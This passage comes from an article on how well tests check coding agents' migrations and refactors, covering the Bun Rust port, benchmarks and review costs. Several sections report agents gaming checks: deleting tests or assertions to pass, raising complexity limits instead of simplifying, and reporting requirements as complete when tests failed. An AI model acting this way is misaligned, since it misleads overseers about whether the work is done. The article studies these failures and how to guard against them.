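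The other two are smaller. Bun can read text that uses two bytes per character, and the Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end, but the Rust version crashed on it. A fuzzer would have found this, as would tests with inputs of every length from 0 to 10 bytes. In the fourth, a command that lists packages to update added a stray letter to their names, so "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr". The Zig code processed the colour codes before inserting the name, while the Rust code processed them afterwards. Comparing the printed output of the two versions would have shown the extra letter.

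None of these tests would have been hard to write, and the old program could have supplied the expected outputs. Sumner relied on the suite and the reviewing agents during the 11 days, and the most intensive search for unusual inputs began only after the merge.

### Fuzzing, security fixes and early users

Sumner distinguishes between merging the Rust code and releasing it. On 14 May he was confident enough to commit the project to Rust, but not to release the Rust version to everyone. For the next three months it was available only as a preview.

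*Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a summary of the project's changes from 11 to 17 May, reports fixes for 36 security issues that an attacker could have reached. The summary does not separate faults introduced by the port from those already in the Zig code. In the same week, the developers began running parts of Bun under Miri, which executes Rust code slowly and checks each use of memory. Using it, they found a serious fault in one of Bun's basic data structures. By July, Anthropic's security tool had reviewed the code 11 times.

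The developers also set up a fuzzer for every part of Bun that reads structured text, from JavaScript to CSS colours. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 pull requests, which is reassuringly few. An agent writes each fix along with a test that reproduces the bug, and a person reviews both. Fuzzing these components would not have found the missing update to the list or the lowered filename limit.

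Rust's guarantees also have gaps. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for some of the safety checks the compiler normally does. Most of these blocks are a single line that deals with one of the C or C++ libraries Bun depends on. The pipe that Rust freed too early shows why those lines need more checking than the rest.

Early users gave better evidence of how the new version behaved in practice. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June. Startup became 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner says that otherwise hardly anyone noticed. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. He estimates that the new version runs on millions of devices. A serious fault in any part of Bun that Claude Code uses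 would have become obvious quickly, but one application leaves much of Bun unused.

Prisma, a database company that hosts customers' programs on Bun, had found two faults in the Zig version, one of which was a memory leak. A short script read the same stored file repeatedly in a container with 1 GiB of memory. On the Zig version, memory use passed a warning level of 900 MiB after about 96 reads, and on a longer run the system eventually killed the script. On the Rust version, memory use peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 reads.

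The other fault appeared after Prisma paused an idle program and later resumed it. Bun still counted the program's old database connections as live, so new queries waited forever for one to become free. On the Rust version, the connections recovered. Prisma launched a public test of its hosting service on the preview, but said only that these particular failures had gone away. It based this choice on its own tests, which reproduced faults that Bun's suite had missed. Others who depend on a migrated program can run their own tests too.

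### The release of Bun 1.4

The migration took 11 days to reach the main code and another 14 weeks to reach a stable release, Bun 1.4, which Willison (2026) dates to 20 August. Sumner had announced it for 7 July, and Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the promises that followed as the date slipped. Piirainen, who had moved all his development to Bun, worried that agents were producing more than people could handle. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's agent on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. By mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests in total.

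The delay doesn't show that the port was bad, because version 1.4 also brought a long list of new features, and its developers could have released the translation alone much earlier. But a team planning a similar port should allow for months of review, fuzzing and trial use after the tests pass, rather than budgeting for 11 days.

According to the Bun 1.4 release notes, the new version fixed more than 2,900 issues and passed 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program whose behaviour Bun tries to match. Node.js's developers wrote those tests, so they are a useful independent check on Bun. But they could not show whether the port preserved Bun's existing behaviour, because the old version had failed them.

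Bun 1.4.1 followed on 4 September with fixes for 202 issues. Its release notes label at least 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could end too early. One standard way of deleting a folder and its contents stopped working, which affected a popular database package. On some Macs, Bun could no longer find addresses on a company's private network. The notes don't separate regressions caused by the port from those caused by other changes, so the 15 can't simply be added to Sumner's 19.

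The next day, *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) announced fixes for two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced. One made bundled programs fail to load because two variables ended up with the same name. The other could keep a web request's data in memory for as long as an unrelated timer was running. The translation can't have caused these, since it was months old by then. They suggest that Bun's suite routinely misses some regressions, whether a person or an AI writes the change. It would help to know how many regressions a typical release of the Zig version had, but nobody in this dispute has published a count.

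In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduced another port, a TypeScript type checker based on one written in Go. The checker passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests, which a different team wrote to define correct behaviour.

### Can the suite be trusted if it missed the old bugs?

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, made the sharpest objection a day after Sumner's account appeared. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code can be good enough to catch the bugs in a million unreviewed lines of Rust. Much of his post concerns the relationship between the two projects, which had broken down long before. He also disputes Sumner's statement that Bun was already fuzzing its features around the clock, saying that Bun's team had told Zig's developers it wasn't fuzzing anything. Neither offers records, but the objection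 about the tests doesn't depend on whether Kelley is right about the rest.

A list of released bugs is little help in judging a test suite, because it includes only the bugs the tests missed. One would also need to know how many they caught. The port gives some idea of that number, because the suite found failures in 972 files at the first attempt.

Tests also have less to catch in a migration, because they only need to detect differences that the translation introduced. If the old program leaks memory and the new one leaks just as much, users are no worse off. Many of Bun's old bugs involved unusual timing, such as a script closing a connection while Bun was still writing to it. A test suite can be poor at finding such bugs and still catch a translated function that returns the wrong answer. Bun also gained a second check for memory faults when it moved to a language whose compiler rejects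 many of them.

But the regressions show that the suite was incomplete even by this weaker standard. It did not cover extreme but realistic sizes, a leftover byte, or one particular sequence of edits on a release build. These gaps existed when Bun was written in Zig, but they mattered less because developers were changing a small part of the code at a time, and code that nobody touches rarely breaks. The migration translated every file, so any of the untested behavior could break.

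The filename limit also weakens the argument that old bugs are harmless if the port preserves them. The mistake in the last overflow block was harmless only because the limit was so high. When the port preserved the mistake but not the limit, projects began to crash.

Kelley calls the code unreviewed, but Sumner would disagree. Two agents reviewed each change, and Sumner read a lot of the code himself alongside the original. He can't have read it all, since reading a million lines in 11 days would mean 64 lines a minute without sleep. The agents' reviews caught real faults, but the same model wrote the code and reviewed it, and nobody measured how many faults the reviews missed.

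The objection shows that the suite could not catch everything. It is much weaker against what Bun's developers did, because they used the suite to decide on the merge and then spent three months looking for what it had missed. The Rust version was measurably better than the Zig version in several ways. Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig release that were gone from the Rust version by July, although some of those fixes came from deliberate work after the port. In one test, building the same project 2,000 times in a single process used 609 MB of memory, down from 6,745 MB.

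The Bun port is also weaker evidence than it first seems that tests set the limit. Bun already had a very large test suite before 2026, and nobody had managed such a port. Sumner did not expect the experiment to work when he began, and Kelley admits he hadn't thought the technology was ready. The port became feasible because the model improved, and the suite then made it possible to accept the model's work. Gergely's list of requirements seems about right: an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how it will turn out.

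### Earlier migrations at Google and Airbnb

Companies used language models for large migrations before agents could attempt one like Bun's. The companies divided the work into small changes, and people usually read each one.

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of migrations that included widening IDs from 32 to 64 bits. Over twelve months, three developers completed 39 migrations with 595 code changes. A language model generated about three quarters of the changes, and the developers estimated that the work took them half as long as it would have by hand. The system searched for places that might need editing, prompted the model for the edit, and ran builds and tests before people reviewed the result.

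In this kind of migration, an ordinary test suite can pass without testing the point of the change. The largest signed 32-bit number is 2,147,483,647. If every test uses a customer number such as 12345, the tests pass whether or not the agent has converted every variable. At least one test in each part of the program has to use a number above that limit. The old program can't supply the expected answer for these tests because it can't handle such numbers.

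*Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* (Covey-Brandt, 2025) reports that Airbnb converted nearly 3,500 test files from one testing library to another in six weeks, after estimating that the work would take a year and a half by hand. An automated process sent each file to a model, checked the result and returned any errors to the model for another attempt. It finished 75% of the files in four hours and 97% after four days of improvements to the process. Engineers completed the rest.

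In a project like this, developers can check the converted tests by running them on the existing program. This exposes wrong expected answers, but a test that has lost its assertions will still pass. Airbnb wanted to preserve both the purpose of the original tests and their code coverage. Coverage cannot show whether the purpose was preserved. A closer check would be to plant the same faults in the program and compare how many the original and converted tests detect.

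### Java upgrades and the coverage requirement

Most migrations are smaller than a move to a new language. A company may need to move to a newer version of Java because the old one no longer gets security fixes. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such upgrades, built from 228 open-source projects written for Java 8. The agent has to make each project work with Java 17 or Java 21.

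A project that compiles after the upgrade may still behave differently, and an agent can make a failing test suite pass by removing tests. *FreshBrew* therefore uses only projects whose tests run at least half of the code. An upgrade counts as a success only if the project compiles, passes its tests and keeps line coverage within five percentage points of the original level. If an agent deletes a module's failing tests, coverage usually falls too far for the upgrade to count.

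The rule has two weaknesses. An agent could delete a test's assertions but keep its calls to the code, which would leave coverage unchanged. In a large project, the tests for a small but important module may also account for less than five points of coverage, so an agent could remove them all without breaking the rule. A team can deal with the second problem by applying the limit to each module separately.

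The best model in the original study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, upgraded 52.3% of the projects to Java 17. Current models are far stronger, so that figure is weak evidence of what they can do. How the projects were selected matters more to a team deciding what to delegate. The researchers had to leave out poorly tested projects because they could not have told a good upgrade from a bad one, and the owners of those projects couldn't either. Judging by the low coverage of the merged Python changes described earlier, many projects would fall below the study's threshold.

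### Migrations with weak checks

Hassnain's retest of programs converted from C to Rust, described earlier, is the clearest evidence from 2026 that weak checks let faulty translations through. The systems had accepted dozens of them, even though they had tests and a strict compiler, as Bun's agents did. But Bun's tests had grown over five years of use, while some of the research systems had almost no inputs to test with.

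That evidence exists only because the researchers had released both the original programs and the translations, which companies rarely do. A company whose migration fails may quietly go back to the old version, and one whose tests are too weak may never start, so neither leaves much to study. Companies that do publish often have something to gain. Bun's account promoted a model that Anthropic sells, and the early reports from Google and Airbnb came from the teams that had built the tools. A success rate based on such accounts would be far too high.

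Published successes can also look different later. In July 2026, Lockwood noted that two other celebrated demonstrations of agents' work, Anthropic's C compiler and Cursor's web browser, had gone months without a change. They may simply have served their purpose as experiments. Bun, by contrast, has users who report its faults, and most of what is known about the limits of its test suite comes from the months they spent using the new version.

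## Refactoring: what tests cannot judge

A migration is mostly done once the program behaves as it did before. But a program that needs refactoring already behaves as it should, so an agent would pass every test without changing anything.

### Two refactors that pass the same tests

Suppose the shop calculates a customer's total in two places, at the checkout and on the invoice, and each has its own copy of the delivery rule:

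```
def checkout_total(amount):
    if amount >= 100:
        return amount
    return amount + 5

def invoice_total(amount):
    if amount >= 100:
        return amount
    return amount + 5
```

The shop asks for tidier code. One agent moves the rule into a function of its own:

```
def delivery_fee(amount):
    return 0 if amount >= 100 else 5

def checkout_total(amount):
    return amount + delivery_fee(amount)

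def invoice_total(amount):
    return amount + delivery_fee(amount)
```

Another agent shortens both functions but leaves a copy of the rule in each:

```
def checkout_total(amount):
    fee = 0 if amount >= 100 else 5
    return amount + fee

def invoice_total(amount):
    fee = 0 if amount >= 100 else 5
    return amount + fee
```

The shop's tests try both totals with orders of 20, 100 and 150. Both refactors pass all six tests, and so does the original.

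Next month the shop lowers the limit for free delivery to 80. An agent has to change one number in the first version and two in the second. If it changes only the checkout in the second version, a customer who orders goods worth 90 sees a total of 90 on the website and 95 on the invoice. The six old tests still pass, because none of them uses an amount between 80 and 100.

The first version is better only if both totals should always follow the same policy. If the shop plans to charge business customers differently on their invoices, two separate rules might be easier to work with. The better refactor therefore depends on what the shop will want later, which can't be learned from tests of what the program does today.

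### What agents refactor in real projects

The largest study of agents' refactors covers 14,998 commits (saved sets of edits) to Java projects. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, found that agents set out to refactor in 26.1% of them. The kinds of edit were broadly similar to people's, although agents renamed variables more than twice as often (7.6% of refactoring edits against 3.3%). The stated reasons differed much more:

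| Main reason for refactoring | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Easier maintenance | 52.5% | 11.7% |
| Readability | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| Reusing code | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| Removing duplication | 1.1% | 13.7% |

The two columns are not closely comparable. The figures for people come from an earlier survey of Microsoft developers, while a language model assigned the agents' reasons from commit messages and similar text. The model tended to use "maintenance" as a catch-all, so some of the commits it labelled that way may also have removed duplication. If agents really removed duplication as rarely as the figures suggest, they would usually produce something like the second version of the shop's code.

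Horikawa and colleagues also counted code smells, patterns that often indicate poor design, such as an overlong function. The median number of design smells was 77.5 both before and after the agents' refactors. The mean fell by about 7, so a few commits must have removed many smells and most removed hardly any. Refactors that reorganized functions and their contents typically shrank the affected classes by 15 lines. But the study measured only the classes that agents had edited, so code that an agent moved elsewhere would also count as a reduction.

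People do not reliably refactor better than agents. Horikawa and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 10% of people's refactors removed code smells and over 30% introduced new ones. Their own results show that agents' refactors often change little that these tools can measure, but do not show that a person would have improved the same code more.

### Following instructions and choosing what to improve

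Agents have more trouble with large refactors than with typical benchmark tasks. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 170 refactors from real projects in seven languages, with a precise written description of each. The developers' own solutions changed 11.5 program files on average, and one task from NASA's flight software involved 244 files in total. GPT-5.2, the best of six models, completed 41.2% of the tasks, but only 21.8% with a simpler set of tools.

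The agents usually found the central files and edited them correctly, but stopped before updating everything that depended on them. Tests are good at catching such omissions, because a program often fails as soon as one part calls a function that no longer exists. The low scores therefore mostly reflect what the agents could do, and are little help in judging which finished refactors a team could safely accept. Current models are also considerably stronger than GPT-5.2.

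*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) judges structure as well as behaviour by combining each project's test suite with rules that search the code for patterns. Some rules describe patterns that the refactor should remove, and others describe patterns it should introduce. For the shop, one rule could look for the delivery limit inside `checkout_total`, and another for a call to a shared fee function. These rules would reject the second refactor even though it passes the tests.

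The benchmark uses 100 large refactors that human developers made in real projects. When agents received detailed instructions, the best model scored 69.6% on a measure that combines passing tests with matching the rules. When they received only a general area to improve, in prompts averaging 38 characters, every model scored below 8%. Asking for several proposals and picking the one closest to the developers' choice raised the best score to 20.6%.

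This measure penalizes an agent that finds a different but equally good refactor. Thillen and colleagues had a model remove rules that enforced arbitrary choices, such as a particular name, but the remaining rules still describe one team's decision. However, when they looked at individual cases, they found that agents took shortcuts and made minimal changes unless told to plan first. The gap between 69.6% and 8% is probably too large for differences in taste to explain fully. It suggests that someone who knows how the program is going to develop should choose the refactor, even if an agent carries it out.

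### Tests that depend on internal structure

So far the shop's tests have checked only the totals. Suppose the checkout gets its fee from a small function called `checkout_fee`, and an old test calls that function directly. An agent that merges the two rules would naturally delete `checkout_fee`, and the test would then fail even though every customer would still pay the right amount.

The agent can rewrite the test, or keep `checkout_fee` just for the test, which leaves unnecessary code behind. It can also leave the duplicate rules alone. The suite then passes, but the shop gets no refactor. An agent forbidden to edit tests has only the last two options.

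Large refactors can require a lot of test editing. In the refactors that Shi and colleagues selected, developers changed an average of 4.5 test files and 186 lines of test code. These averages don't show how common such edits are, because the researchers selected only commits that changed both tests and program files. They also reviewed every test suite by hand to remove tests that required incidental details. Such tests are a problem elsewhere too. In an audit that the researchers cite, OpenAI found them in 35.5% of the unsolved SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined.

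A team can avoid most of this conflict by changing the tests first. In the shop, someone would replace the test of `checkout_fee` with characterization tests of the two totals, confirm that they pass on the old code, and merge them as a separate change. The agent can then reorganize the code that computes the totals without changing any tests.

In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a second agent follows experts' instructions to write tests that fit each submitted solution. Solutions can therefore be structured differently, but the tests are only as reliable as the agent that writes them.

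### Working code that maintainers would not merge

Poor structure is only one reason that working code may be unsuitable for a project. In August 2025, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

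The agent's code passed all of the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 points). METR's researchers then read 15 of its changes, including 4 that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All 4 passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, 3 had problems with formatting or type declarations, and 2 had other faults such as verbose or brittle code. One implemented the main function incorrectly, an ordinary bug that the maintainers' tests had missed.

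The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed the tests, and 42 minutes on average across all the changes. The first figure is about a third of the time the maintainers had spent, so the agent had still done useful work. These are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the agent was a basic one that nobody had tuned for them. Many of the faults were mechanical, and a formatting tool or a standing instruction to write documentation would deal with some of them.

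METR's 2026 follow-up supports these results with a larger sample, covering 95 tasks instead of 18 and five models instead of one. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The tasks were much smaller, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines compared with more than 500 in the first study, so the problem also affects small changes. The reviewers ignored missing tests, which had been a fault in all 4 passing changes in 2025, so they might have rejected even more under a project's normal standards.

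Maintainers also looked at a small sample of changes that had failed the tests. They would have merged a change for only 1 of 27 tasks, so nearly all the disagreement came from code that the tests accepted. Benchmark scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' approval. That trend is weak evidence, because the difference shrinks when METR includes only models that were the best at their release.

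Most of these tasks were not refactors, but a team that merges whatever passes its tests will accumulate code that is verbose or ignores conventions, which a later refactor has to clean up.

### Passing most tests without finishing the job

Test results can also mislead when an agent passes most of the tests. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed agents in a simulated company with 26 colleagues and gave them 101 assignments, each in a different real codebase. An agent had to learn what to build by consulting colleagues and company records, then write the code and hand it over. Hidden tests then checked the new behaviour.

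The two leading models passed about 63% of those tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7 of 101, and GPT-6 Astra completed 8 (Cornelißen 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). The initial instructions were about 200 words long, and the important requirements were typically spread among six colleagues.

Part of this gap is simple arithmetic. If an assignment had six independent requirements and an agent met each one 63% of the time, it would meet all six only 6% of the time:

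```
0.63^6 = 0.06
0.79^6 = 0.24
```

The second line shows the expected result if the agent met each requirement 79% of the time. Xuan tried something close to this by giving GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start. This raised its share of passed tests by about 16 percentage points, but it completed no more assignments. The failures apparently are not random, and most assignments may contain at least one part that the agent cannot do even when it knows what to build.

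Communication problems caused further failures. Claude Opus 5.5 directed 93% of its first questions about a requirement to the right colleague, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents often did not ask again when a colleague put off answering. Tests failed for 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete.

The hidden tests were a very good check on the work, but a real team would not have had them. With only the project's existing suite, the team might have seen every test pass and a report claiming that the job was finished.

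### How a codebase loses coherence

Jenn Cooper, technology chief at Forestwalk, argues that developers are too quick to see tests as the remedy for the messy code that agents leave behind. "Tests verify that code does what it did before," she writes in a passage quoted in *Link: Test Coverage Won't Save You* (Pike, 2026), but they don't show whether the earlier behavior was right. In her view, unit tests, which check one small part of a program, at best help keep that part consistent. At worst, they make it harder to improve how well the whole codebase fits together, which is where agents are weakest.

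For example, an agent that adds a third total to the shop's invoice, for telephone orders, might copy the fee rule again and write correct tests for it. A reviewer would see a small change that works. After ten such changes, anyone updating the delivery policy would have to find every copy of the rule. Merging the copies would also take more work if tests call each one directly.

The best measurements of this kind of decline come from Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*. They gave agents 36 programs to build, each in three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. At each stage the agent received new requirements and had to extend its own earlier code, without seeing the tests. One program began as a text search for Python files and later had to handle other languages and search by code structure. An agent that had built everything around Python would have to rewrite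 much of its code.

Orlanski and colleagues measured how far the complexity of a program had piled up in a few functions. They start from a standard count of the independent paths through a function. The function `delivery_fee` has two paths, one for large orders and one for small ones. They calculate a weight for each function, then the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths:

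```
weight = paths × √(lines of code)
erosion = weight of functions with more than 10 paths / total weight
```

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines and 20 paths, and ten functions of 25 lines and 2 paths each. The large function has a weight of 200, and the small ones have a weight of 10 each, or 100 in total. Erosion is therefore 200 out of 300, or 67%.

Agents' programs averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and the share of duplicated or needlessly wordy code rose in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240. The model wrote nearly identical blocks of code for seven options instead of one function to handle them all.

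Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, though by smaller amounts. Comparing the speeds is somewhat unfair to the agents, because a small new program can change character much faster than a large established one. High erosion also does not prove that code is hard to change. The cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last, as Cooper's argument would predict, but the programs were also getting bigger and the requirements harder.

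Instructions to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code helped at first, cutting GPT-5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21%, but in most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage. With the instructions, GPT-5.5's program also passed every test at fewer stages, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. For code that agents will extend many times, a good instruction at the start does not replace later refactoring.

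### Automatic checks on structure

Cooper recommends broader automatic checks rather than concluding that people must read everything. Pike, who works with her approach in mind, has been impressed by how well these checks guard against agents' mistakes, though he gives no figures.

In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a programmer describes rebuilding an internal web dashboard with agents and trying several kinds of check on the code.

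The simplest of these limited the length and complexity of functions. The limits were off by default, and after the programmer turned them on, agents broke up many large functions. But agents often raised the complexity limit instead of simplifying the code, and suggested good refactors only when pressed. As a side effect of the length limits, some parts of the web page became long chains of tiny components that passed the same values down to one another.

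Dependency rules state which parts of a program may use which others. Under one rule, the code that fetches data from outside services could not use the code that coordinates it. Agents broke such rules a handful of times, read the error message and corrected themselves. These checks work well because the code always either passes or fails, but they can only enforce rules that can be checked from file names, folders and imports.

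Counts of the connections between files were much less useful. An agent that analysed them reported one component as among the biggest problems, although the programmer had added it to connect the others.

A reviewing agent that read the code itself, using detailed instructions by the software designer Vlad Khononov, did far better. It found three almost identical files for handling requests, and a page that had its own version of something two other pages already shared. It also explained that an earlier change to how users choose dates had touched more than 40 files because agents had created an object to hold those values but used it only in some places. A second run of the same review found a problem that the first had missed, so one clean review would have been weak evidence that the code had no such problems.

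This evidence comes from one programmer and one application, and nobody measured whether later changes became easier. It suggests that rules can maintain a structure once somebody has chosen it, but that finding a better one still takes judgement from an agent or a person.

Experts can turn some judgements about quality into tests. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks for which engineers wrote checks covering whatever would make a maintainer refuse a change. For nearly half the tasks, they also confirmed that the checks gave the right results for alternative solutions, lazy solutions and solutions designed to fool the checks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with credit for partial success. But the engineers wrote separate checks for each task and worked from a finished solution, which few teams could do for everyday changes.

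An option that takes less work is to test whether the refactor makes the next planned change easier. Before merging, a team can have an agent make that change twice, once on a copy of the old code and once on the refactored code, then compare how much it had to edit. In the shop's case, changing the delivery limit would take one edit in the first refactor and two in the second. The trial covers only the change the team planned, but that change is often the reason the team wanted the refactor.

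### Security and performance

A refactor can also make a program less secure or slower while every answer stays correct. If the new fee function wrote each customer's address to a log that anyone could read, tests of the totals would still pass. The programmer with the dashboard therefore ran separate tools to check for insecure code and leaked passwords, and had agents regularly review the program against a security checklist. Another review checked specific rules about personal data, such as that users' names must never reach the browser.

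Speed is easier to test because the team can compare the new program with the old one. The database built with the agents' C compiler gave the right answers far too slowly. A refactor might cause a similar but smaller slowdown by looking up the delivery policy for every item in an order instead of once. A team can run both versions on a large, realistic order and reject the new one if it takes, say, 20% longer. Times vary from run to run, so counting database requests or executed instructions usually gives a steadier result.

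## Deciding which tasks to hand over

Because tests check some parts of a project far better than others, a single rule for the whole project, such as letting agents merge whatever passes, will be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others. It is better to decide one task at a time, using five questions:

1. What would show that the result is wrong?
2. What could reveal it: the existing tests, the old program, a written specification, or only a person?
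3. How much of the affected code do those checks reach?
4. What would an undetected error cost?
5. How quickly could the team reverse it?

If nobody can answer the first question, the team should **keep the work with people** until somebody can. An agent could still write a draft, but nobody would know whether to accept it. People should also keep tasks where an error would be disastrous and permanent, such as deleting customers' records, unless the team can try the task on a copy first.

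When a wrong result would be easy to recognize but no test checks for it, the team should **build checks first** if the old program or a specification can supply the expected answers. If only a person can judge the result, or if writing the checks would take longer than reading the change, the team can **delegate with human review**. It can **delegate with automatic acceptance** when the tests check nearly all the affected behaviour, the agent cannot weaken those tests, and an error would be quick and easy to reverse.

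Coverage alone is not enough to answer the third question. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, 13 mutants survived in a file with 100% statement coverage.

There is no good basis for a fixed cut-off, such as 80% coverage. A rough estimate of the expected loss is more useful:

```
expected loss = error rate × (1 − detection rate) × cost of an undetected error
```

An hour of review or a day of writing tests is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the value of the time it takes. The last term, the loss from an error, includes the answer to the fifth question because errors that are slow to reverse do more damage.

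### Three tasks in a billing system

Suppose a company sells office software by subscription and sends 20,000 invoices on the first of each month. A developer costs $100 an hour, or $800 a day. The company is considering handing three tasks to an agent. All figures in this example are illustrative.

The first task is to upgrade the library that displays old invoices on the website. The tests open hundreds of saved invoices and compare the text on the page. If they missed an error, some customers couldn't read an invoice and would contact support. The company could return to the old version in ten minutes, so an error might cost $2,000.

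The second task is to refactor the code that calculates invoices, which has almost no tests. An error that affected 5% of a month's invoices would make 1,000 of them wrong. If each costs $30 to correct, the total is $30,000. The company could restore the old code in ten minutes here too, but it could not take back invoices it had already sent.

The third is a new discount of 10% for customers who pay annually and 15% for customers with more than 50 users. If 500 customers received the wrong price, correcting their invoices would cost $15,000.

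| Task | Time spent on tests first | Diff coverage | Mutation score | Error rate | Detection rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library upgrade | None | 95% | 88% | 5% | 80% | $20 |
| Library upgrade | One day | 98% | 93% | 5% | 90% | $10 |
| Invoice refactor | None | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% | $2,850 |
| Invoice refactor | One day | 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% | $300 |
| Discount rule | None | 20% | 10% | 30% | 10% | $4,050 |
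| Discount rule | One day | 95% | 85% | 10% | 80% | $300 |

The 20% coverage for the discount rule is close to the average that Dipongkor and colleagues found for new features in Python. In practice, the team would have to guess all the detection rates, as well as the figures for the new rule, whose code doesn't exist yet.

The company can accept the library upgrade automatically. Half an hour of review would cost $50 and could save at most $20, while a day of writing tests would cost $800 and save $10.

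For the refactor, building checks first is cheaper than relying on review alone. Two hours of review would cost $200, and if the reviewer caught half of the errors, the expected loss would fall to $1,425, for a total of $1,625. To build the checks, a developer would spend a day running several thousand past cases through the old code and recording the invoices, which the new code would then have to match. That would cost $800 and leave an expected loss of $300, for a total of $1,100.

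An hour of review after that would cost $100 and save about $150. Somebody should look at the refactor anyway, since the tests cannot show whether the code has become easier to work with. After the day of testing, the decision therefore changes from building checks first to delegating with a short review. Even if the new tests caught only 60% of errors, the total cost with the day of testing and the short review would be $1,500, slightly less than with review alone. The tests could also be reused for the next change to the invoice code.

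The discount rule has a high error rate because the request is unclear. For a customer who pays annually, has 60 users and would normally pay $1,000, adding the two discounts gives a price of $750, applying one after the other gives $765, and applying only the larger gives $850. An agent could program any of these without a bug and still charge the wrong price. The work should stay with people until somebody chooses how the discounts combine.

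Most of the day on this task therefore goes into deciding what the rule is. The person responsible for prices lists a dozen customers with the correct total for each, including one with exactly 50 users. Separate agent sessions then write the tests and the code, as for the parcel surcharge. The examples raise the detection rate, and they also lower the error rate because the agent that writes the code can read them. The company can then delegate the rule if the same person spends an hour checking the totals for some real customers.

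A review by another AI model would not replace the examples. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular business, such as how an insurer charges for part of a year. The reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of the errors, depending on how obscure the convention was. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known points. All five reviews raised some other issue instead and declared the implementation correct.

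### How much people can review

Little evidence supports the guess that a reviewer catches half of the remaining errors. Researchers have mostly measured how often people review agents' changes, which is easier to measure than how many errors they catch.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from agents, and 16% showed some human participation. Of the human comments, 28% were instructions to an agent. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that a person and an AI had produced together received no review or comment from anyone else. A second person seldom left any sign of having checked these changes, though some people may have read them without commenting, and the developer who worked with the AI may have checked the code.

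Review also takes longer as agents produce more. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* associates AI assistants with 98% more merged pull requests. The median time in review was 91% higher in the company's 2025 data and 441% higher in its 2026 data. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, so its customers may not be typical. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

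Suppose five developers each spend 90 minutes a day on review. Together they can review 15 changes for half an hour each. If agents submit 40 changes a day, the developers can either leave 25 unread or spend about 11 minutes on each of the 40. Accepting the library upgrade automatically therefore also frees time to review the discount rule.

A team can also make each review easier. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who generally did not reject changes just because an AI had written them. They wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond a passing test suite, and someone to answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. If these are missing, the reviewer has to do the extra work. The survey covers only stated preferences and does not show that meeting them helps reviewers catch more errors.

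*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* suggests paying more attention, when time is short, to files that many other parts of the program use. It also describes the list of exceptions the agent had made for itself, by suppressing a warning or raising a limit, as a good starting point.

### How often merged changes need fixing

Later bug fixes give some idea of how many errors get past both tests and reviewers. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged agent changes in popular open-source projects for 30 days. In 22.9% of cases, a later bug fix edited at least one of the same files. The researchers then used a language model, which they checked against human judgements, to assess whether the later change had corrected the earlier one, and found that it had in only 4.5% of cases.

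Over the same period and within the same projects, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's. About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent that made the change. The 4.5% is a minimum, because the study could not count fixes made after 30 days, fixes in other files, or faults that nobody noticed. Dipongkor and colleagues cite earlier research in which nearly a third of merged agent changes later needed bug fixes or refactoring, a much broader category.

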